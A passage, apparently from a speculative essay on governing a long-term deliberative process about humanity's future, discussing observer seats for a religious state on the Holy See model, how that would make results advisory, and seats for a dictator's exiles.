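The religious state could also have a seat with no obligation to adopt the results. The Holy See, which governs the Catholic Church, has been a UN observer since 1964 and speaks in General Assembly debates but does not vote. On similar terms, the clergy could present their theology, hear the replies and keep their laws unchanged. Other governments would soon ask for the same arrangement, and if all of them got it, the reflection's results would only be advisory. That would be a large loss for any plan to divide up the galaxies,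 which would need a separate binding agreement, but a much smaller one for questions about how to live, over which the organisers have little authority anyway. The dictator would probably use his seat for propaganda, so the organisers would need to reserve other seats for people who had escaped from him.
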